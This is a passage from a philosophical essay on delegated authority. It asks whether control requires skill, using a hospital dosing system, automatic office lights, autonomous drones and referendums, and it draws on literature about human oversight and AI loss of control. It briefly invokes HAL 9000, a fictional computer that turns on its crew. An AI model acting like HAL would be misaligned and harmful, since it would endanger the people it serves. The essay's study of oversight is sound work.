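# Control, Competence and Responsibility in Delegated Authority

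## What do authority, control and competence mean in delegation?

Delegation means authorising someone else to perform a task or take a decision on one's behalf. A minister delegates to a civil servant, a consultant to a junior doctor, a board to a chief executive, and more and more people now delegate to software. People have limited time, talent and energy, and delegation lets them draw on someone else's. The person or body that hands over the task is the delegator, and the person, body or software that receives it is the delegate.

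That definition is close to the one that Adamo (2023), in *Authority, Delegation, and Plans*, gives after surveying how different fields use the word "delegation". Economists mostly mean a transfer of decision rights down the ranks of a firm. Legal theorists mean a transfer of powers, for example from states to an international criminal tribunal. In political theory, citizens delegate to their government. All these uses involve authorisation. In one of Adamo's examples, a supervisor delegates the running of a workshop to an intern, who may then use data and materials that were previously off limits. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that a delegator does more than divide a job into parts. The delegator also assigns responsibility and authority, and with them some accountability for the outcome.

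Adamo's definition does not require the delegate to be competent at the task. Competence is a standard for delegating well. The General Medical Council's *Delegation and referral*, which sets rules for doctors in the UK, requires them to be confident that a colleague has the knowledge, skills and training for a task, or will be adequately supervised, before delegating it. A consultant who ignores this rule and gives a procedure to an untrained junior has still delegated it, though badly. Someone can therefore hold delegated authority without the competence to use it.

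### Ana and the dosing system

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's automated system calculates drug doses and releases them to patients on the wards. The hospital's director gives the night manager, Ana, authority to override it. She can log in and press a button that stops the scheduled dose and lets her enter a different one. The same screen shows the dosing chart, with the patient's weight, kidney function, other drugs and the safe range. Ana is a conscientious and capable manager, but she has never learned to read dosing charts, so she can't tell whether ten milligrams is right for a patient or far too much.

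Ana has authority, which here means the right to decide. Philosophers describe such authority as a normative power, an ability to change people's rights and duties by following a recognised procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a state that enacts a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, creating a duty for drivers to obey it. The director's decision works in a similar way on a small scale. It permits Ana to press a button that she could not have touched before without tampering, and it gives the nurses reason to let her decision stand, whether or not she can read the chart.

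Ana also has causal power, because pressing the button changes the dose. Causal power and the right to decide can each exist without the other. A visitor who finds the terminal unlocked can change the dose but has no right to, and if a technician disconnected the button, Ana would keep her right to decide but could not change the dose.

Information and skill are harder to distinguish because people at work usually have both. A pharmacist at home in bed has the skill to set the dose but no chart to apply it to, while Ana has the chart but lacks the skill. She has the information in the sense that every relevant number is on her screen, but none of those numbers gives her a reason to press or not to press. She lacks competence, which is the skill and understanding needed to achieve one's aims reliably rather than by luck.

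Suppose the system gets 98 of every 100 doses right, and Ana, who can't tell good doses from bad ones, occasionally overrides it on a hunch. About 2 in 100 of her overrides will stop a bad dose. On average, she will stop 49 good doses for each bad one, and each time she will have to guess at a replacement. Her overrides make a real difference to patients, but she can't direct them at the bad doses.

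This inventory leaves out "control" because people use the word for almost any mixture of the items in it. Two senses need to be distinguished. Direct control means steering a task oneself while it is being done, which is what Ana has or lacks at the moment of the override. The director may have overall control, which is the capacity to set, keep, change or end the arrangement under which Ana and the machine do the work.

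### Delegating, ordering, asking advice and abandoning

The director could have involved Ana in other ways, and they make different demands on her.

Owens argues in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that a command creates an obligation by announcing it. In Owens's example, an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car. The soldier isn't supposed to weigh the inconvenience to the motorist or the effect on the army's relations with citizens, because that was the officer's job. If anyone complains afterwards, the soldier can refer them to the officer. Owens thinks this is more than an excuse, because responsibility for the act has actually passed to the officer.

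Delegation leaves the judgement to the person who receives the authority. *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle*, from the Australian Government Solicitor, explains that in Australian public law, people who hold a delegated statutory power must exercise their own discretion. Private employers can attach more conditions than that, and the line between a detailed delegation and a loose order is blurry. If the director phones and says "cancel the midnight dose in bed 4", Ana can do it without reading the chart. If the director says "override the system when a dose is wrong", Ana has to decide which doses are wrong, and she doesn't have the skill to do that. An unskilled person can often carry out an order perfectly well, but the lack of skill becomes a problem when she has to make the decision herself.

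Someone who asks for advice keeps the right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to *act*, from theoretical authorities, whose judgements are reasons to *believe*, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis. If Ana rang the pharmacist, she would be consulting a theoretical authority, who could tell her that the dose is too high but couldn't order her to change it. In practice the difference may be very small. Owens accepts that someone who cannot weigh the reasons, and so follows an expert's advice, is letting the expert decide. Economists distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actually determining what is decided). *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, places real authority with whoever controls information and initiative. During the call, the pharmacist would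 hold real authority over bed 4, though Ana would keep formal authority.

Abandoning a task is different from delegating it. A director who switched the system on, went home and left nobody in charge of it would have abandoned the task, since no one would have accepted it on the director's behalf. A delegator remains connected to the task. For statutory powers in Australia, the rules set out by the Government Solicitor treat what the delegate does as done by the delegating authority, which can still use the power itself. Medicine also recognises referral, in which another professional or service takes over part or all of a patient's care. The General Medical Council distinguishes this from delegation, in which a colleague provides the care on the delegating doctor's behalf.

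### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Suppose a patient gets a wrong dose one night. Knowing what responsibility usually requires helps us judge whether Ana is responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually recognise two conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for moral responsibility. The control condition concerns whether the person had enough freedom or control in acting. The knowledge condition, or epistemic condition, concerns whether the person was aware of what they were doing, what might come of it and why it mattered. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this pairing through the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to Aristotle, describing it as a capacity to understand the considerations that bear on an action and a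 capacity to direct one's own behaviour.

The encyclopedia's main illustration closely resembles Ana's situation. John presses a button, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John moved his finger exactly as he wanted, yet he seems blameless because he didn't know he was starting a treadmill. The entry lists four things a person might need to be aware of to be fairly blamed: the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it.

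Ana does better than John on most of these. She knows that she is overriding a dose, though not that she is, say, replacing a safe dose with a dangerous one. She also knows that wrong doses injure people, and that she could leave the button alone or ring the pharmacist. As for consequences, she foresaw only that someone might be harmed, and the entry describes a dispute over whether that is enough. Some philosophers think it is, while others think a person must have foreseen the specific kind of harm that occurred.

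Another difference, which may matter most, is that Ana knows she can't read the chart, while John doesn't know that he is missing anything. Most philosophers hold that ignorance is at most a partial excuse when the person is at fault for it, so how far Ana is excused depends largely on what she did about the gap she knew she had. The General Medical Council expects doctors in that position to seek help, even if they have already agreed to do the task on their own.

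Competence affects whether a person meets the knowledge condition. For example, a person learns that a dose is too high by reading the numbers on a chart, so someone who lacks the skill to read the chart also lacks that knowledge.

Whether the control condition requires competence is much less settled. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts that condition as met when a person could practically have chosen *not* to be a cause of what happened, for instance because nobody was forcing them. This requires no skill. Nobody made Ana press the button, so if she presses it she meets the condition as fully as a pharmacist would. But control can also mean being able to bring about the result one wants, and in that sense skill seems essential. This skill involves more than knowledge, since a nurse can know the right dose but lack the skill to set the pump correctly.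 The competence condition is the claim that a person controls a matter only if they are competent to steer it towards their aims. Much of the dispute about people like Ana is over whether to accept this claim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes an orthodox view that keeps control and knowledge distinct, and a minority view that treats knowledge as a component of control. On the minority view, Ana's failure to understand the chart counts against her control, whereas on the orthodox view she might have full control and lack only knowledge. The two views can therefore disagree about what Ana controlled, even though the patient gets the same dose.

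Competence here is distinct from *moral* competence, a term common in the same literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* explains it as the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations, and discusses the fictional JoJo, a tyrant's son whose upbringing has left him unable to see that torturing people is wrong. Ana has moral competence, since she cares about the patient in bed 4 and would do the right thing if she could tell what it was.

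### What "responsible" can mean

People who ask who was responsible for the dose may be asking several things at once. They may only want to know what caused it. Causal responsibility is cheap, in the sense that a faulty sensor can have it, and so can someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The other senses take more:

- Blame is the resentment, criticism or demand for an apology that people direct at someone for falling short of a moral standard.
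- Answerability is being the person whom others can fairly ask for reasons, whether or not the reasons turn out to be good ones. (Some philosophers use the word more narrowly.)
- Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position.
- Legal liability is exposure to punishment, or to an order to pay compensation, under the law.

These four kinds of responsibility can fall on different people after a single event. The hospital might have to compensate the patient for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, since the law often makes employers liable for what their employees do at work. Ana might owe the patient's family an explanation without deserving their anger. The director gave Ana the role responsibility of correcting wrong doses, but Porter and colleagues propose that a duty attached to a role should be achievable given the person's capabilities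 and the support available. Ana can't correct wrong doses if she can't recognise them. By that test, the director should not have given her this duty, at least not without a pharmacist she could phone.

Suppose the system schedules a dose several times too high one night. Ana looks at the chart, sees figures she can't interpret, and doesn't press the button. The patient is badly harmed. If authority and a working button are enough for control, then Ana controlled the dosing and can't defend herself by saying the matter was out of her hands, even though she could only have guessed when to press the button. If control also takes skill, she did not control the dosing. But the director had handed the decision over and was asleep, and no one can sensibly blame the machine. Nobody on duty that night had both the right to change the dose and the ability to see that it needed changing, so it becomes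 unclear who answers for the harm.

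## Can people control what they have handed over?

The hospital director had set up the arrangement with Ana and the dosing system, and could have changed it the next morning, but was asleep on the night of the overdose. Whether the director controlled the dosing that night depends on whether people can control something while doing nothing to it.

### The driver who coasts downhill

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can control what they have handed over. He imagined a car rolling downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the wheel or the brakes. Frankfurt thought the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready to step in if necessary and can do so more or less effectively.

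Control depends on both being ready to step in and being able to change what happens. A driver asleep at the wheel isn't ready, and an alert driver whose brakes and steering have failed can't do anything useful. Neither is guiding the car, even if it reaches the bottom of the hill safely.

Frankfurt wanted to explain what separates the things people do, such as waving, from the things that merely happen to them, such as twitching. Donald Davidson's influential theory holds that a movement is an intentional action only if a suitable desire and belief caused it. Someone flips a switch because they want light and believe that flipping the switch will provide it. But the right desire and belief can also cause an accident. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much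 that his grip slips. Di Nucci argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that the climber let go unintentionally because he had no control over the rope at that moment, and that a theory of action should therefore start from control.

This control must be passive. If controlling were itself an action, and acting meant moving under one's own control, the explanation of action would be circular. Frankfurt's example of a driver shows how someone can have control without performing a separate act of controlling.

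Alfred Mele objected in 1997 that the driver isn't so passive. He argued that nobody can be satisfied with a car's speed without some desire or intention about how the car should move, and that it seems natural to say this desire causes the coasting. Di Nucci replies that Mele has shown only that the driver *may* have such an intention. Perhaps the driver just intends to get home, has no view about coasting, and would step in only if something threatened the trip. Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions, which discusses a bystander who fails to jump into the water to save a drowning child. Sartorio argues that the bystander stays on the bank because he never formed an intention to jump in, not because he formed an intention to stay. The driver who doesn't brake could be in a similar position. Di Nucci's reply is fair, but it still leaves the driver with a goal and enough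 awareness of the road to notice a threat to it.

### From habits to office lights

The same idea can be applied to machines. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argue that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear robots. They open with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is an ideal colleague for the first part of the film and then tries to kill the crew. Both parts of the story appeal to people's mixed feelings about delegation, and the two philosophers think part of the fear comes from a mistake about what control is.

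The chapter's argument starts with physical skills. Someone who has just received a new PIN thinks about each digit, but a few weeks later types it while thinking about something else. Getting better at the task has let them hand it to processes that run without attention. The same is true of walking, which the chapter illustrates with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's contrast between an adult strolling along a pavement and a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind. The mountaineer has to think about every step, so he does far more controlling than the pedestrian, but it would be odd to conclude that he has more control over where his feet end up.

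Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio conclude that control is a capacity, whereas controlling is an activity. The pedestrian example shows that people can have the capacity without the activity. For the reverse, they imagine a security guard who watches a bank's entrance all night and learns in the morning that robbers got in from underneath. She was controlling without having real control. (They say the same of a tennis player who watches the ball intently but can't play.) They admit that the guard example is debatable. Perhaps she did control the door, and the robbers went around it. Even then, watching more closely would not have given her control over the floor.

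If control is a capacity, people can hand over the activity and keep the control. The main example is a university department's corridor, where the lights now come on automatically when someone walks through the door. On the chapter's account, the staff have outsourced flipping the switch and still control the lights. They may even have more control than before. Suppose people used to forget to turn the lights off, or not bother to, three nights a week. They had direct control of the lights on those nights, but the department still wasted electricity.

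The argument therefore makes a weaker claim, that handing over the activity need not reduce control, and a stronger one, that it may increase it. The weaker claim is enough to answer people who think that automation means losing control by definition. The stronger claim also requires the delegate to be better at the task than the person who gave it up. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio suppose that the delegate usually is better, since otherwise it isn't obvious why anyone would delegate, but they add that people also automate for other reasons, such as commercial pressure to buy automatic lighting.

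The analogy has a gap, because delegating to a habit is good evidence of one's own skill, while delegating to a machine is not. The person with the PIN can stop paying attention because they have become more competent. The office staff never got any better at operating lights and only installed a competent device that someone else had built.

Another objection to the analogy is that a drone can malfunction and fly off in a way that a person's own body can't, and that people know their own minds and bodies better than they know any machine. In the chapter, the two philosophers reply that bodies malfunction too, perhaps less predictably than engineered machines, and that people often don't know why they act as they do. They mention Freudian slips, and experiments in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Other researchers have disputed whether those experiments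 replicate, so the philosophers rely on them only conditionally.

### A meeting or an off switch

All this assumes that the staff keep overall control of the practice even though they have given up direct control of the task. In the case of the lights, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think this requires a decision procedure that the staff take part in and that can reverse the arrangement. The staff chose automatic lights at a department meeting, and they could vote to remove them at the next one or call a meeting to do so. If the university's administrators had installed the lights and the staff had no influence on the decision, the staff would not control the lights, even if the lights suited them perfectly.

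A stricter test of control would require a button that returns the lights to manual operation. Against this, the chapter describes a guest who objects to the lights on reasonable grounds, perhaps because a more efficient system is available. The staff could hardly tell her that they have no control over the lights because the corridor has no button. They would have to admit to some control and offer to raise her objection at the next meeting. The example is persuasive partly because, as the two philosophers acknowledge, the lights already serve everyone's purposes.

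Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio reach a different verdict about weapons. Suppose a political leader helps decide to hand military tasks to autonomous drones that have no shut-down button. In their view, the leader may be responsible for what the drones do but no longer controls them. They point out that people can be responsible for events beyond their control if they had some control over earlier things that could reasonably be expected to lead to those events.

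But the leader is in the same position as the department on both tests. Each has access to a decision procedure, and neither has an off switch. If the department controls its lights but the leader doesn't control the drones, something other than these tests must explain the difference.

The difference between the two cases is probably how fast the harm arrives. If the lights start flashing on and off, the department can wait three weeks for its next meeting with only some annoyance and a little wasted electricity. If a drone turns towards the wrong house, a vote to ground the fleet would have to take effect within seconds. A decision procedure gives people control over a harm only if it can work before the harm happens. The chapter doesn't state this condition, and says that exact criteria are hard to establish and may depend on the context, but a condition about speed would account for both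 of its verdicts.

Whether the leader has control also depends on what the leader is supposed to control. The leader can still vote to end the drone programme, and so has overall control of it, but has no control over tonight's flight. Many people are suspicious of drones and think that handing critical tasks to a machine must reduce overall control, a belief that Di Nucci, in *Are drones out of control?*, traces to a flawed idea of what control is. They may be wrong to think that the leader has lost control of the programme, but right to think so about the flight.

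An off switch can't replace the decision procedure either. A cleaner who knows where the fuse box is can turn off the corridor lights, but can't decide when they should come on, replace them with something better, or prevent the staff from restoring the power in the morning. Overall control includes setting, keeping and changing an arrangement as well as ending it, and an off switch only lets someone end it, sometimes temporarily.

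### When direct control is better

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio don't recommend delegating everything. They describe two risks, and they think that direct conscious control is preferable when there is reason to suspect either of them:

- The routines that guide someone's behaviour without their full attention may conflict with their general goals.
- Some outside agent may take control of their behaviour while they aren't consciously in charge of it, and turn it against their interests.

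Their example of how badly things can go without conscious control is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who drove a long way to his mother-in-law's home while sleepwalking and killed her. Practised drivers need little attention to drive, and this usually serves them well. Parks could still drive that night, but he was not awake to check where he was going.

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci returned to the case three years later in *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility* (2017). The legal literature has traditionally treated what Parks did as involuntary, but they deny this and argue that he was *marginally* responsible. They take the idea from David Shoemaker, who holds that some people are eligible for some of the responses that come with being held responsible, but not others. Shoemaker considers the quality of a person's will, and Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci add the person's moral status and the actual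 effects of what they did. They distinguish Parks from a drunk driver, whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink, and from Bernard Williams's unlucky lorry driver, whose responsibility is only causal. If they are right, losing conscious control weakens responsibility but does not remove it.

Both risks also arise with machines. A hospital may buy scheduling software designed to shorten stays when its wards mainly want fewer patients to come back ill, so the software's routine conflicts with the hospital's goals. A hacker who takes over a drone in flight is an outside agent of the kind the chapter warns about. In both cases, the advice is to keep direct control when one has reason to suspect trouble, but people who don't understand how the software works may have no reason to suspect it until the harm has begun.

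### The control paradox

People often introduce a new technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that it is taking control away from them. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) names this pattern and examines it in autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, medical algorithms and video refereeing in football.

The distinction between direct and overall control explains how people can gain control by giving some up. Someone who buys a self-driving car has less control over each turn but, if the car is good, more control over whether they get to work. The fear of losing control may still be reasonable. If the manufacturer can change overnight how the car drives, without giving the owner a say, the owner is like the staff whose administrators chose the lights.

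Di Nucci applies the same idea to politics. Voters delegate power to representatives to get better government, and many then feel disempowered and neglected. Di Nucci suggests that this lack of direct control may be one of the motives for populism, and that a better understanding of delegation could help.

Elections do pass the decision-procedure test. Voters as a body can remove a government, so they have overall control in the same sense as the department has it over its lights, though they may have to wait years for the next election. It is less clear that any individual voter has such control. In a department of twenty, a lecturer who hates the lights can call a meeting, argue her case and perhaps win, whereas a voter is one among millions. When Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that "we" control the lights, they mean the group, and control by a group doesn't automatically give control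 to each of its members. So a voter who complains of having no control may understand delegation perfectly well and be right about herself, even though the electorate does have control.

Taking direct control back can also leave voters worse off by their own standards. *The Rise of Referendums*, a discussion paper in economics, models a politician who has private information about which policy is best and can either decide or call a referendum. Voters don't trust politicians, because special interests may have captured some of them. In some equilibria of the model, every politician who hasn't been captured, competent or not, calls a referendum, even though this lowers the chance of choosing the best policy. If, for illustration, an honest and well-informed politician would choose the best policy eight times in ten and the voters six times in ten, referendums would lead to two fewer good decisions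 in every ten.

That fits the control paradox well, since the voters exercise more control and get less of what they want. But this is a theoretical model, and the trouble in it starts because voters can't tell honest politicians from captured ones. They can dismiss their delegates, but the right to reverse an arrangement is much less useful to people who don't know when to use it.

### How direct is direct control?

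So far "direct control" has had its everyday sense of steering. Mele (2016), in *Direct control*, looks for a stricter meaning and notes that surprisingly little has been written about it. Mele proposes that people don't control something directly if they control it solely by controlling something else. Suppose that Joe pulls a log to a woodpile with a rope. If he controls the log only by controlling the rope, his control over the log is indirect. If he controls the rope only by moving his arms, his control over the rope is indirect too.

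By this standard hardly anyone directly controls anything outside their own body and mind. A driver with both hands on the wheel controls the car indirectly, and so does a lecturer who flips a light switch. This partly supports Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio. The staff already controlled the lights indirectly before the department automated them, so automation lengthened the chain between the staff and the lights rather than replacing direct control with indirect control.

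The links in the chain differ, though. A rope only passes on Joe's pull, while a drone responds to things that the leader who approved it has never seen and didn't foresee. The everyday distinction between steering and not steering is therefore more useful for questions about delegation than Mele's stricter one.

Mele also separates direct control from *complete* control. In one of his examples, a man called Sol presses either the Q or the P key in an experiment. A randomiser ensures that there is always a small chance that the key will stick before it makes contact, so Sol never has complete control over whether it goes all the way down. When it does go down, he may still have exercised direct control over it, on some accounts of what counts as a basic action. Control doesn't require a guarantee, so a delegate's occasional failure does not prove that the delegator had no control.

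This has a limit. Mele discusses another device, from a debate between the philosophers John Bishop and Peter van Inwagen. Pressing its button makes either a red or a green light flash, each with a probability of 50 per cent, so whoever presses it has no control over the colour. A manager whose delegate gets things right about half the time is in much the same position, since she can start and stop the work but cannot influence whether it turns out well.

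### Control in several dimensions

Both the stronger claim about automatic lights and the control paradox treat control as a matter of degree. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, agrees but thinks control varies in several ways. It can be more or less direct. Someone with a chauffeur controls the car's route by giving instructions, and someone in a bad mood can improve it only indirectly, say by listening to jazz or running in the forest. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in bad weather and when tired, while a weaker driver may have control only on a dry road after a good night's sleep.

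Nyholm then lists five aspects of control: whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions; how well one understands it; whether one can monitor it; whether and how precisely one can intervene; and whether one can change or stop it. Applying the list to the corridor lights shows what the department gained and what it gave up:

| Aspect of control | Staff with a manual switch | Staff with automatic lights |
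|---|---|---|
| Lighting matches what they want | Often not, because people forget | Nearly always |
| They understand the system | Fully | In outline |
| They can monitor it | Yes | Yes |
| They can intervene | At once | Not until the next meeting |
| They can change or end the arrangement | Yes | Yes, by a vote |

The automatic lights are better on the first line and worse on two others. Whether this amounts to "more control" depends on how much each line matters, and there is no common unit for adding them up. Most people would gladly give up the ability to intervene quickly in exchange for corridor lights that reliably do what they want, but they might refuse the same trade for armed drones. The claim that outsourcing can increase control is plausible for the lights because the things the staff lost matter so little in that example.

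Nyholm adds that these aspects of control may be spread across different people, which is a particular problem for delegation. In the hospital, the pharmacist understood the doses, Ana could intervene and the director could change the arrangement. Together they had most of the aspects of control, but no one person had enough of them to save the patient. An organisation like this can look well controlled on paper because someone covers each aspect, but its control depends on those people being able to reach one another in time.

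More direct control isn't always safer. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order. A passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, and it stops abruptly in the middle of the road, causing a serious crash. The passenger had full direct control, but would have been better off in a car that waited until it could pull onto the hard shoulder. This is good evidence for the view that direct control isn't worth keeping for its own sake. But the passenger would still want overall control, meaning some way to change how the car handles such orders.

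### Can an unused capacity explain control?

Frankfurt, and Di Nucci after him, hold that the coasting driver controls the car because of what the driver *could* do. Hendrickx (2023), in *Agentially Controlled Action*, raises a more basic objection. She argues that an unused capacity can't explain the driver's control, and offers breathing as a counterexample.

People usually breathe without doing anything about it, because the brainstem adjusts the depth and rhythm of breathing in response to changes in the blood, mainly in carbon dioxide. But someone who is out of breath after a sprint can breathe deeply on purpose, which helps to restore the oxygen supply. Like the driver, they were ready to intervene when things went wrong and could do so effectively. If that is enough for a controlled action, then every ordinary breath is an action, perhaps even during sleep. But philosophers on both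 sides of the debate regard ordinary breathing as something that merely happens to people.

Di Nucci had anticipated this difficulty. Hendrickx quotes his earlier reply that people can't avoid blinking or breathing indefinitely, so their control over these movements is too limited to count. Yair Levy, who defends a related view, says something similar about blinking and swallowing. Hendrickx answers that many real actions have limits too. Nobody can keep an arm in the air forever, but raising an arm is still an action. Some automatic movements also lack this limit. A determined person could consciously manage their posture all day, and some patients with a fear of swallowing avoid it for long periods. Hendrickx's answer seems to defeat the reply, at least in the form Di Nucci and Levy gave it.

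Hendrickx argues instead that people control a movement only if they actually influence it as it unfolds, often in very small ways. To know that the brakes aren't needed, the driver has to watch the road, predict where the car is going and keep deciding to leave things as they are. Hendrickx cites work by Chandra Sripada in which such decisions take only a few hundred milliseconds. If the driver closed their eyes or started replaying an argument at work, they would no longer be in control, even though they could still reach the wheel and the brakes.

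A defender of Frankfurt can accept that verdict but explain it differently. A driver whose eyes are closed can't see the bend coming, and so can no longer intervene effectively. On this reply, the driver loses control because the capacity to intervene is gone, as it would be if the brakes failed, and attention matters because it preserves that capacity.

For delegation, the defender can concede even more. Hendrickx criticizes a theory of what makes a movement someone's *action*, and overall control doesn't depend on such a theory. The office staff have overall control of the corridor lights if they can decide whether the corridor has sensor-operated lights, even if they aren't the ones turning on the lights each time the sensor does. A capacity theorist could likewise say that the brainstem does the controlling in breathing and that a breath is not an action, but that the person still has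 some control over it because they can take over. This is close to Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's original distinction between control and controlling.

This preserves overall control, but Hendrickx's point about attention still matters for anyone who delegates. Maintaining the capacity to intervene often takes work, and how much depends on how quickly things can go wrong. The department keeps control over the lights if somebody notices a fault within a few weeks. A commander with a shut-down button for a drone keeps control over the flight only while somebody is watching it, so the commander has handed over the flying but not the watching. The watcher must also be able to tell a good flight from a bad one, and Frankfurt's requirement that the driver could step in "more or less effectively" does not specify how well the driver must be able to drive.

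## Does control require skill?

Someone who has never learned tennis can watch the ball intently and think about every movement of their arm, and still have no idea where the shot will go. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio treat control as a capacity, so on their view this novice doesn't control the shot, and the capacity the novice lacks is a skill.

The two philosophers judge the office lights differently. They say the staff control the lights because the staff can reverse the arrangement at a meeting, and they don't ask whether anyone on the staff knows about lighting. If a person needs skill to control a tennis shot, it isn't obvious why a vote should be enough to control a policy.

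The competence condition would make skill necessary for control in both cases. Under this condition, a person controls whether something happens only if she can reliably bring it about when she aims to, in the range of circumstances that matter, and through skill and understanding rather than luck. Competence alone isn't enough, since a pharmacist asleep at home is competent to set a dose but controls nothing on the ward. A person can also meet the condition for one goal and fail it for another, as when the novice controls whether the racket moves but not where the ball lands. The condition leaves open how reliable a person has to be and whether the skill has to be her own.

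### A lucky home run

*The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd, 2021) examines what reliability involves. Its main example of luck is Frankie, a terrible baseball player who hits the practice tee more often than the ball. Intending to hit a home run, Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits one. He got what he intended, and his intention helped to cause it, but he didn't control it.

Shepherd would measure Frankie's control by replaying the swing with small changes. The ball might arrive one mile an hour faster or an inch lower, or Frankie's arms might be slightly more tired. His control over hitting a home run is measured by the proportion of replays in which he hits one, which would be close to zero. Shepherd defines an agent's degree of control over a goal as the agent's success rate at it across a well-selected set of circumstances. In all of these circumstances, a plan that includes the goal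 must help cause what the agent does.

How much control a person has depends on the goal. Shepherd imagines a darts player, Bill, who aims at the bullseye 100 times. He hits it 11 times, gets within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11 for hitting the bullseye but 0.82 for getting within five inches. Control also depends on the circumstances. A pub player may do well at home with his own darts and badly elsewhere, while a professional does well almost anywhere. For this reason Shepherd doesn't think a single number can describe a person's control over something.

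To be well-selected, the set of replays must be big enough that adding more cases would hardly change the result; we would learn almost nothing about Frankie from two replays. It must also be clear which factors stay fixed and which vary. This is easy to get wrong with automated systems. When someone sits beside a working autopilot in calm weather, the flight goes as they wish every time, but we can't learn anything about that person's control from these cases because the autopilot never fails in them.

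Even people who have control sometimes succeed by luck. A professional tennis player may mishit a serve, and the wind may carry it into the corner she was aiming for. She has control over her serves, but on Shepherd's account she didn't exercise it on that one, because exercising control requires the success to come about in a way that usually produces it.

### Reliable luck

If control is just reliable success, people can have it without any skill. Shepherd discusses a case from Mele and Moser in which Mike wins $20 unless he rolls a double six. He can expect to win 35 times in 36. Mele and Moser deny that he controls the result, because he has no influence over which sides land face up.

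Shepherd is willing to say that Mike does have control, while admitting that this sounds wrong. Shepherd argues by comparing Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. Nash can take a deep breath and concentrate, but he can't do anything about the chance of missing that remains. Shepherd thinks this reliability is the most we can ask of Nash, and so sees no good reason to ask more of Mike.

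But Nash could probably bounce the ball off the backboard instead if he decided to, whereas Mike would fail 35 times in 36 if he decided to roll a double six. John Bishop holds that control requires this kind of sensitivity, meaning that if the person had intended something different, their behaviour would have changed to match. Shepherd agrees that people would struggle without it, but doesn't think they need it to control how they carry out a single plan.

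Ana resembles Mike. As long as she never touches the button, patients nearly always get the right dose, which is what she wants. But if she wanted something else, such as gentler doses for frail patients, she couldn't make it happen. Steering something towards one's aims includes being able to change its course when those aims change. By that standard, neither Ana nor Mike is competent, however often things turn out well.

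### Where skill fits into control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in a way that excludes Mike's kind of success. They wrote the paper because people who warn about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. The goals can't be foregone conclusions, such as the sun rising, and the success can't be due to chance alone.

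By this definition, being in control means getting what one wants, which may take more than influence over other things. Chin and colleagues point out that a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry even after a great harvest. They then describe four requirements for control.

One skill involved in control is the ability to set goals and to change them when they stop making sense. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport may need to give up on the original flight and book a later one. Unskilled people can set goals, but they may not know which ones are attainable. A passenger who has taken over an aircraft might head for the nearest airport without realising that its runway is too short.

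Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding, intervening, and sensing again to see what the intervention did. Ana can sense through her screen and intervene with her button, but the deciding step between them is missing. Chin and colleagues draw on a cybernetics theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which implies that a good decision-maker needs a model of whatever they are trying to regulate. Ana has no such model, so she can't predict, as a pharmacist can, what ten milligrams will do to a patient with weak kidneys.

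The next requirement, also from Ashby, is enough variety of response to cope with whatever the environment does. A heater that can warm a room on a mild day but not in a blizzard doesn't have enough. Chin and colleagues distinguish the responses a system *can* make from those it *will* make in practice. Ana's terminal lets her enter any dose a pharmacist could, but she doesn't know when to use most of them, and a better terminal would only add to the options she can't use.

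Finally, the parts of a system must have goals that support the goals of the whole. A delivery company loses control of its parcels if the driver steals them. Ana shares the hospital's goals, so her problem isn't one of alignment. That may be hard to tell from a distance, because a manager who cancels good doses by mistake leaves the same record as one who cancels them out of spite. Chin and colleagues similarly note that a part of a system that decides badly can look, from higher up, as if it has the wrong goals.

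Lack of skill therefore impairs control most in the middle of the loop, where someone has to decide what to do. It also narrows the range of responses a person can use. Chin and colleagues describe a person overseeing an assembly process that is too complex for their abilities. The overseer can't work out what to do, so they do nothing, and the oversight predictably fails. On the night of the overdose, Ana also couldn't work out what to do and did nothing.

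Whoever sets the goals doesn't need the skill to achieve them. A courier company can deliver parcels reliably even if none of its managers can drive a truck. The drivers are part of the system the company uses to reach its goals, and their skill makes up for what the managers lack.

### Missing skill, missing information and missing time

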